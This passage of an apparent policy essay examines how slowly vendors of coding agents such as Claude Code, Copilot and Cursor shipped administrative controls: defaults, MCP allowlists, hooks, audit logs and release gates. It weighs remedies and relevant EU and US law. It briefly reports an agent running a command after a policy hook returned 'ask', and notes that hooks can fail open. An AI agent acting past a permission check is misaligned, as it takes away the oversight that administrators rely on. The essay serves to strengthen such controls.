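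One of the maintainers acknowledged that authorization had been "a bit more top down" than other additions. This weakens the defence for the missing login, since the maintainers didn't wait for the same kind of evidence before adding authorization. They also had OAuth to build on, although they had to change parts of their first version within three months.

Lane (2025), who writes about software interfaces, is much less charitable in *No Auth on Initial MCP Was Not A Bug*, arguing that the omission was deliberate and that MCP was meant to reach as much company data as possible, as quickly as possible. Both accounts treat the missing login as a choice, but Lane offers no direct evidence of this motive. About two weeks after the launch, the maintainers were also reviewing a proposal for sending credentials, and authorization had been in the specification for 33 days when Lane's post appeared.

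Other early controls turned out to be poor guesses. GitHub's first MCP allowlist checked local servers by name, and within a year GitHub was recommending a different system. On 21 October 2026, Anthropic added a telemetry event that recorded each tool call stopped or flagged by a permission rule, hook, sandbox or other check. It stopped sending the event on 27 October, without giving a reason in the changelog. A customer who had built an alert on the event would have had to start again.

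A vendor can lessen this problem by starting with a simple control and improving it. Anthropic let marketplaces tie a plugin to a branch or tag 18 days after plugins launched, and to an exact commit after 103 days. Releasing the weaker version first didn't prevent the stronger one. Customers may trust the early version too much, so the vendor has to explain its limits.

How long a vendor can reasonably wait to ship a control depends on what it still has to learn. Waiting is most justified for detailed rules for a shared protocol, because a mistake affects many companies. An off-switch and a minimum version number involve almost no guesswork, yet Claude Code's administrators waited 465 days for the latter. Logs are harder to design well, but a vendor can store basic events first and improve the format later, so that customers don't lose the records from the months in between.

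## What would close the gap

A vendor can close the gap by shipping the control sooner or by withholding the capability from organisations until the control is ready. Withholding the capability doesn't make a rule or a log arrive sooner, but organisations go without the feature in the meantime instead of using it unprotected. Customers and lawmakers can press vendors to do either.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves | Who does it |
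|---|---|---|---|
| New features stay off until an administrator decides | Exposure before anyone has decided | Late rules, hooks and records | GitHub, if the customer chooses it |
| New clients follow existing rules | Coverage gaps | Rules that don't exist yet | GitHub, in some cases |
| A public table of controls and clients | Gaps that customers didn't know about | The gaps themselves | GitHub |
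| No general availability without basic controls | Finished products that lack them | Previews | No clear example |
| A shared format for records | Logs that don't match | Logs that don't exist | OpenTelemetry, unfinished |
| Customers delay, filter or limit the tool | Their own exposure | Everyone else's | Goldman Sachs, among others |
| Legal minimums | Some missing records and unsafe defaults | Most detailed rules | The EU, from December 2027 |

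### Off until an administrator decides

GitHub has changed what happens when an administrator leaves a setting unconfigured. On 3 November 2025, it released the agent mode switch set to "Enabled". The next day, it fixed a fault in how Copilot policies passed from an enterprise to its organisations (GitHub, 2025). If the enterprise left a policy unconfigured, its organisations would now get "Disabled" and could not enable the feature themselves. GitHub called this the intended behaviour.

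The following July, GitHub chose the opposite default for models. It announced in *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026) that new generally available models would be on unless an administrator opted out, so that nobody had to turn on each one by hand. Administrators had 28 days to change the setting before GitHub began applying it on 26 August.

GitHub then extended the idea to features. According to Digital Matters' *GitHub Copilot Default Enablement* (2026), it announced a similar policy on 24 September, to apply from 22 October. Administrators could choose one of three settings:

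- **Enabled**, the default, makes current and future features available unless an administrator has turned them off.
- **Disabled** keeps unconfigured features off and requires an administrator to approve each new one.
- **Let organizations decide** passes the choice down to each organisation's owners.

The new default covers the policy on MCP servers, which GitHub introduced in July 2025 as off by default. A company that never changed that policy would find, 15 months later, that its developers could connect Copilot to outside tools. Convective, a consultancy that sets up such tools, says in *GitHub Copilot Defaults Flip Oct 22* that this is the one setting it would never leave to a default.

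A company that chooses "Disabled" gets something close to a default-off rule for everything, since preview features stay opt-in under any of the three settings. But the rule works only for features that have their own policy. It would not have stopped agent mode, which had no account-level policy for 214 days, or plugins, which arrived inside Copilot CLI, a client that many companies had presumably already enabled. To cover such cases, GitHub would have to treat a major new ability inside an existing client as a new feature.

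GitHub already sorts models by risk. *About default availability of Copilot models* lists several kinds of models that stay off regardless of the customer's default setting, including previews, models with downloadable weights and models outside GitHub's data retention agreement. In November, GitHub (2026) added Claude Fable 5.2, which requires data retention, and kept it off for business customers until an administrator enabled it.

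The same approach could work for features. A vendor could turn on a faster search or a new menu automatically, but wait for a decision before turning on anything that reads new data, runs commands or contacts another system. MCP would clearly need a decision.

GitHub is also considering an end to silent defaults. In *Global model policy generally available* (2026), GitHub asked customers about making the global model policy an explicit decision and removing the state in which a model follows the default. That would bring back some of the work GitHub had just removed, but it would show that somebody at the customer's company had made a choice.

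### Making new clients follow old rules

From its first release, a new client can read an organisation's existing rules and refuse to run where it can't enforce them. VS Code does something similar when it turns off Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents for companies whose managed settings those agents can't follow.

If GitHub had applied this to Copilot CLI, a company with an MCP allowlist would have waited 26 days after general availability to use the CLI, which seems a minor delay. A company with content exclusions would have waited at least 157 days, and many would rather have used the CLI without the exclusions. Administrators therefore need to be able to grant exceptions to the refusal, as VS Code now allows.

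Another way to avoid gaps is to put several clients under one policy. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that the cloud agent, Copilot Chat on its website and Copilot Chat on phones would share a single policy. A company that wanted the chat without the agent presumably lost that option. Another drawback, which the German site KIberblick noted in *Copilot-Umbau* (2026), is that GitHub would store chat data permanently after the merger. In the same month, GitHub gave the Copilot app and the CLI separate policies, and probably neither approach suits everybody.

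Inheritance also needs a rule for conflicts. If a developer gets Copilot from two organisations in the same enterprise, GitHub usually applies the less restrictive policy. A strict organisation's restriction may therefore not apply to developers who also belong to a more permissive one, even when every client enforces the rules correctly. The stricter policy almost always applies when the licences come from two different enterprises.

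### Publishing what applies where

Publishing a coverage table takes little work compared with building a control, and GitHub already does it. Its table covers nine policies, including those for MCP servers and content exclusions, across eight places where people use Copilot. That makes 72 combinations, too many for most administrators to test themselves.

GitHub warns that the table shows where a policy applies, not what each agent can do. For example, the web search policy doesn't apply to the cloud agent, which can still reach the internet. An administrator who turned off web search would be wrong to conclude from the missing coverage that the cloud agent can't go online.

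A table showing which controls work in which clients would be more useful if it also gave the date and version in which each combination began to work, the plan it requires, and what happens when the control fails. For the MCP allowlist, the entries would be "18 November 2025" for VS Code Stable and "version 1.0.11, 23 March 2026" for Copilot CLI. A customer could then work out how long its rule had been missing from each client.

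Vendors would have to keep the table current, which they have found difficult with ordinary documentation. GitHub's Chinese-language page, for example, still listed the CLI's MCP gap 38 days after a release closed it. Automated tests would be more reliable. For every release, a test could set a rule, attempt the forbidden action in each client, and record the result in the table.

### No general availability without the controls

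A vendor could refuse to call an agent generally available until it has an off-switch, a record of the agent's actions and a point at which the customer can block one. Applying that test to past launches shows how much it would cost:

| Product | What was missing at general availability | Extra wait |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | Session records and inference hooks | At least 118 days |
| Claude Code | Blocking hooks, then session records | 411 to 446 days |

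A four-month delay seems reasonable for an office agent that keeps its history on employees' laptops. A delay of more than a year for Claude Code is harder to defend, especially for individual developers who had no use for an employer's log. Anthropic would probably have built the records sooner if the launch had depended on them, so these figures are best read as upper estimates of the time needed.

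A vendor could also pass the test by changing only the product's release label. Claude for Chrome stayed in beta for eight months after organisations got access. A gate tied to general availability would have let Anthropic sell the extension to businesses throughout that time without any record or blocking point. It would be better to apply the gate when organisations first get access, and to require only a basic version of each control. A log of tool names, times and users would be enough to start, as long as the vendor adds the content later.

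Administrators can even lose a control when a feature becomes generally available. In Power Platform, Microsoft's set of tools for building business apps, they can switch off Copilot features that are in preview. Once a feature is generally available, they have to ask Microsoft Support to switch it off. Power Platform isn't a coding agent, but it shows that a vendor may think customers no longer need to refuse a feature once it is finished.

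### A common record of what agents do

A company that uses Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor gets three different kinds of record. To find every agent that deleted a folder last week, an investigator has to know what each vendor calls a shell command and where it puts the user's name. A common format would let one search cover all three. For the old build folder, a record could look like this (the field names are invented):

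```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-01T14:05:09Z",
  "acting_for": "maria@example.com",
  "client": "terminal",
  "tool": "shell",
  "input": "rm -rf /tmp/build",
  "decision": "deny",
  "decided_by": "company hook",
  "check_completed": true
}
```

The last three fields record the policy decision. If the hook had crashed and the command had run anyway, `check_completed` would be false, and the company could search for every action that had not been checked.

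The nearest thing to a shared format is OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions, a set of agreed names for the items in telemetry. Its conventions for AI agents, and those for MCP added in version 1.39, are still unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gave their status as "Development" in April 2026, and in May the database company Greptime (2026) found no public timeline for making them stable. The project moved them to their own repository in June. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reported that the project had made no official release there by 21 August.

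This matters because names still change. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system`, the field that identified the model's provider, with `gen_ai.provider.name`. An alert that searches for the old name finds nothing in the newer records and gives no error. Fngi (2026) warned in October, in *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進*, that dashboards can silently lose data this way, and advised companies to translate names into their own fixed set before storing the records.

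OpenTelemetry advises products built on version 1.36 or earlier to keep using the older names by default and offer the newer ones as an option. This protects existing dashboards, but two products can both follow the advice and still use different names.

In November, OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) described a way to speed up adoption. A team of AI agents inspects a software framework, writes the code that produces telemetry and checks the output against the conventions. Engineers review the plan and the finished code. If this method works well, more products could support the format sooner, though somebody still has to settle the names used in the conventions.

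That month, GitHub instead began streaming Copilot agents' activity to Agent 365, Microsoft's service for managing AI agents, according to KBY Technologies. This helps companies that already use Microsoft's service, but it doesn't give Cursor or Claude Code a format to share.

Hooks have become a rough standard for policy decisions because vendors copied Claude Code's. Similar formats can be risky when they don't mean the same thing. In May, for example, Codex ran a command after a script had returned "ask". MCP's interceptors could provide a proper standard, but the proposal is still a draft. Even a finished format wouldn't help if a vendor keeps no record, and client telemetry sent from a laptop could still be trusted only as much as the laptop itself.

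### What customers can do themselves

Companies can delay installing new versions. They can enforce the delay centrally with Claude Code's required version range, and with ordinary device management for other tools.

Waiting also protects against tampered software. *Who in your business should have an AI coding agent?* (Heaton, 2026), an article on the website of the technology advisory firm Steelwise, links to a case in which Cursor's marketplace offered an altered version of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. The altered version opened a backdoor on the machines of developers who installed it. Because it carried the real extension's name, a list of approved extensions would not have blocked it, but a rule to wait one day would have.

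The same rule would also hold up security fixes, unless vendors released them separately from new abilities.

A company can also send its agents' traffic through its own gateway between the client and the model. The gateway receives each tool call the model proposes, so it can block a command such as `rm -rf /tmp/build` before it reaches the client. Anthropic's inference hooks provide a similar check without the company having to run the whole connection.

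One gateway can apply the same rule to several vendors' agents, which no vendor's own control does. But the company has to keep it running, and a fault can stop everyone's work. The gateway also collects prompts and source code in one place, which makes it an attractive target for attackers. It only works for traffic that passes through it, and Cursor's agent mode doesn't send its traffic to a customer's proxy.

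#### Making controls a term of purchase

In an open letter, Opet asked suppliers for better defaults, but buyers can require them by contract. A buyer could ask for 28 days' notice before a new ability turns on, which GitHub has given voluntarily, and for a record of agents' actions from the first day of use. Before paying, it could also insist on seeing a command blocked in every client. This demonstration would address Anderson's point that buyers can't easily tell a secure product from an insecure one.

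This remedy can shorten any kind of lag, because the vendor loses money by being late. It mostly helps customers large enough to negotiate. Smaller firms benefit only if the vendor gives the resulting control to all customers, but Cursor has kept its main enforcement tools on the Enterprise plan.

#### Goldman Sachs limits who gets the tools

Goldman Sachs took a simpler step. Bloomberg reported on 2 November 2026 that the bank had updated its internal guidance in October to restrict Claude Code and GitHub's coding tools to its engineers. Traders and bankers lost access after months of use. According to KIberblick's *Goldman Sachs* (2026), they had used the tools to monitor clients' trading flows and to produce text and charts. "Strats", who work between trading and software engineering, kept their access.

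A Goldman spokesperson told Bloomberg that the bank considers factors "including productivity and risk management" before deciding who keeps a tool. Goldman hasn't linked the restriction to any incident, so this isn't evidence that a missing control caused it. As recently as July, the bank's chief information officer praised non-technical staff for building software with AI.

KIberblick reports that restricting access by job has left the affected teams without an internal replacement for now, slowed their work and annoyed some staff. The restriction does nothing about the agents that Goldman's 12,000 engineers still use, so the bank needs the same rules and records for those agents as before.

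Heaton argues that people unfamiliar with publishing code are most likely to leak something by accident, and cites a study by the security company Apiiro. When a Claude Code user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", the client may save the exact command in a settings file, including any password in it. Apiiro found 104,185 of these files in public GitHub projects, and 1,122 of them contained at least one password or other secret. In half of the affected projects, the file had been public for at least 217 days.

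Those figures don't show whether engineers or other staff published the files, so they are weak support for restricting agents by the user's job. They are more relevant to approval prompts, because a prompt meant to keep a person in charge had created a new place for passwords to leak.

### What the law requires

Most requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of digital products, will apply from 11 December 2027. The act covers software sold in the EU and any remote processing by the vendor that the software needs to work. It should normally cover coding agents that people install, such as a terminal client or code editor, but may not cover an agent offered only as a website.

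Two of its requirements bear directly on late controls:

- Products must have a secure configuration by default.
- They must record and monitor relevant internal activity, including access to data and changes to it, and let the user opt out.

The secure-default and recording requirements both apply "where applicable", based on the vendor's own risk assessment. The law doesn't define a secure default for a coding agent, so a client that starts with approval prompts and a sandbox might comply even if an employer has no way to turn the client off. The recording rule doesn't require a central log or one that users can't edit, so a session file on the developer's laptop might be enough. The opt-out could weaken the recording rule further if the developer, rather than the employer, counts as the user.

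Products on the market before that date have to comply only if the vendor substantially modifies them afterwards. That exception probably won't help vendors that add new abilities every few days. The law could therefore lead vendors to provide basic records and safer defaults sooner, but it probably won't lead them to add blocking hooks or an MCP allowlist.

The EU's AI Act has stricter logging rules, but they apply to few coding tools. High-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically, and the companies that supply or use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

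Writing software, including fixing tests and editing code, isn't a listed use. An agent doesn't become high-risk just because a bank uses it to write a credit-scoring program, although the finished program may be high-risk. An agent could come under the rules if a company used it to evaluate its own developers' performance, since monitoring and evaluating workers is a listed use.

In its 2023 secure-by-design guidance, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) asks software makers to provide high-quality audit logs at no extra charge. Anthropic and Cursor reserve audit logs for Enterprise customers, so following the guidance would help the small firms that currently have to build their own.

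Pressure of this kind has worked before. In July 2023, Microsoft agreed to include more security logs in its standard cloud plans after hackers broke into US government email. The State Department had discovered the intrusion with logs that cost extra. CISA had pushed for the change, but the breach had also embarrassed Microsoft, so CISA's guidance wasn't the only reason Microsoft agreed.

CISA's secure-by-design guidance remains voluntary, and federal support for it has weakened. Two officials who led the work left the agency in April 2025. In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew a rule that had required federal agencies to collect security statements from software suppliers, although agencies may still ask for them. This leaves individual buyers with more of the responsibility for pressing suppliers on security.

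### Slower access, paper controls and unmanaged tools

GitHub's *Simplified Copilot model enablement experience for individual users* (February 2026) justifies turning new models on automatically by saying that immediate access "reduces friction". This is convincing for individuals, since the person who wants the model is also the person who would have to enable it. In a company, the developer wants the feature but an administrator has to answer for it, so the control is meant to add some friction.

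A default-off rule can still cause unreasonable delays. If a vendor releases something every few days and an administrator reviews requests once a quarter, users could wait months for useful, harmless features. A company can avoid much of this delay by setting a deadline for each decision and approving low-risk categories in advance. Vendors can help by stating in each announcement what new data, commands or systems a feature can access.

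A harder objection is that these remedies would produce controls that exist only on paper. A release gate gives vendors an incentive to ship the weakest hook that counts, and administrators with fifty default-off features to review have an incentive to approve them all. The hooks that failed open and the Cursor switch that didn't save its setting would both have counted as controls in a coverage table.

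Regular testing is the best way to close the gap. A company can put a harmless folder on a test machine, forbid its deletion, and, after every update, ask each agent to delete it. If the folder disappears, the control doesn't work in that client. The company should also check that the attempt appears in its log, and repeat the test with the hook deliberately broken to see whether it fails open. Settings need checking too, because administrators change them over time. GitHub recommends reviewing who can edit Copilot policies and watching the audit log for changes.

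Strict rules may also push employees towards tools their employer doesn't manage. A developer who can't use a new agent at work can buy a personal subscription, which most of the controls described here wouldn't cover because they apply to the company's account. GitHub partly prevents this by cancelling a user's individual Copilot plan when they join a company's plan, but the user could open another account or choose another vendor.

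There is no evidence that Goldman's traders did this. The risk is greatest when people lose a tool they rely on and get no replacement, which is a good reason to decide whether to allow a tool before they start using it. A company that removes an agent can block it on managed devices, but it should also offer an approved alternative for the work people were doing with it.
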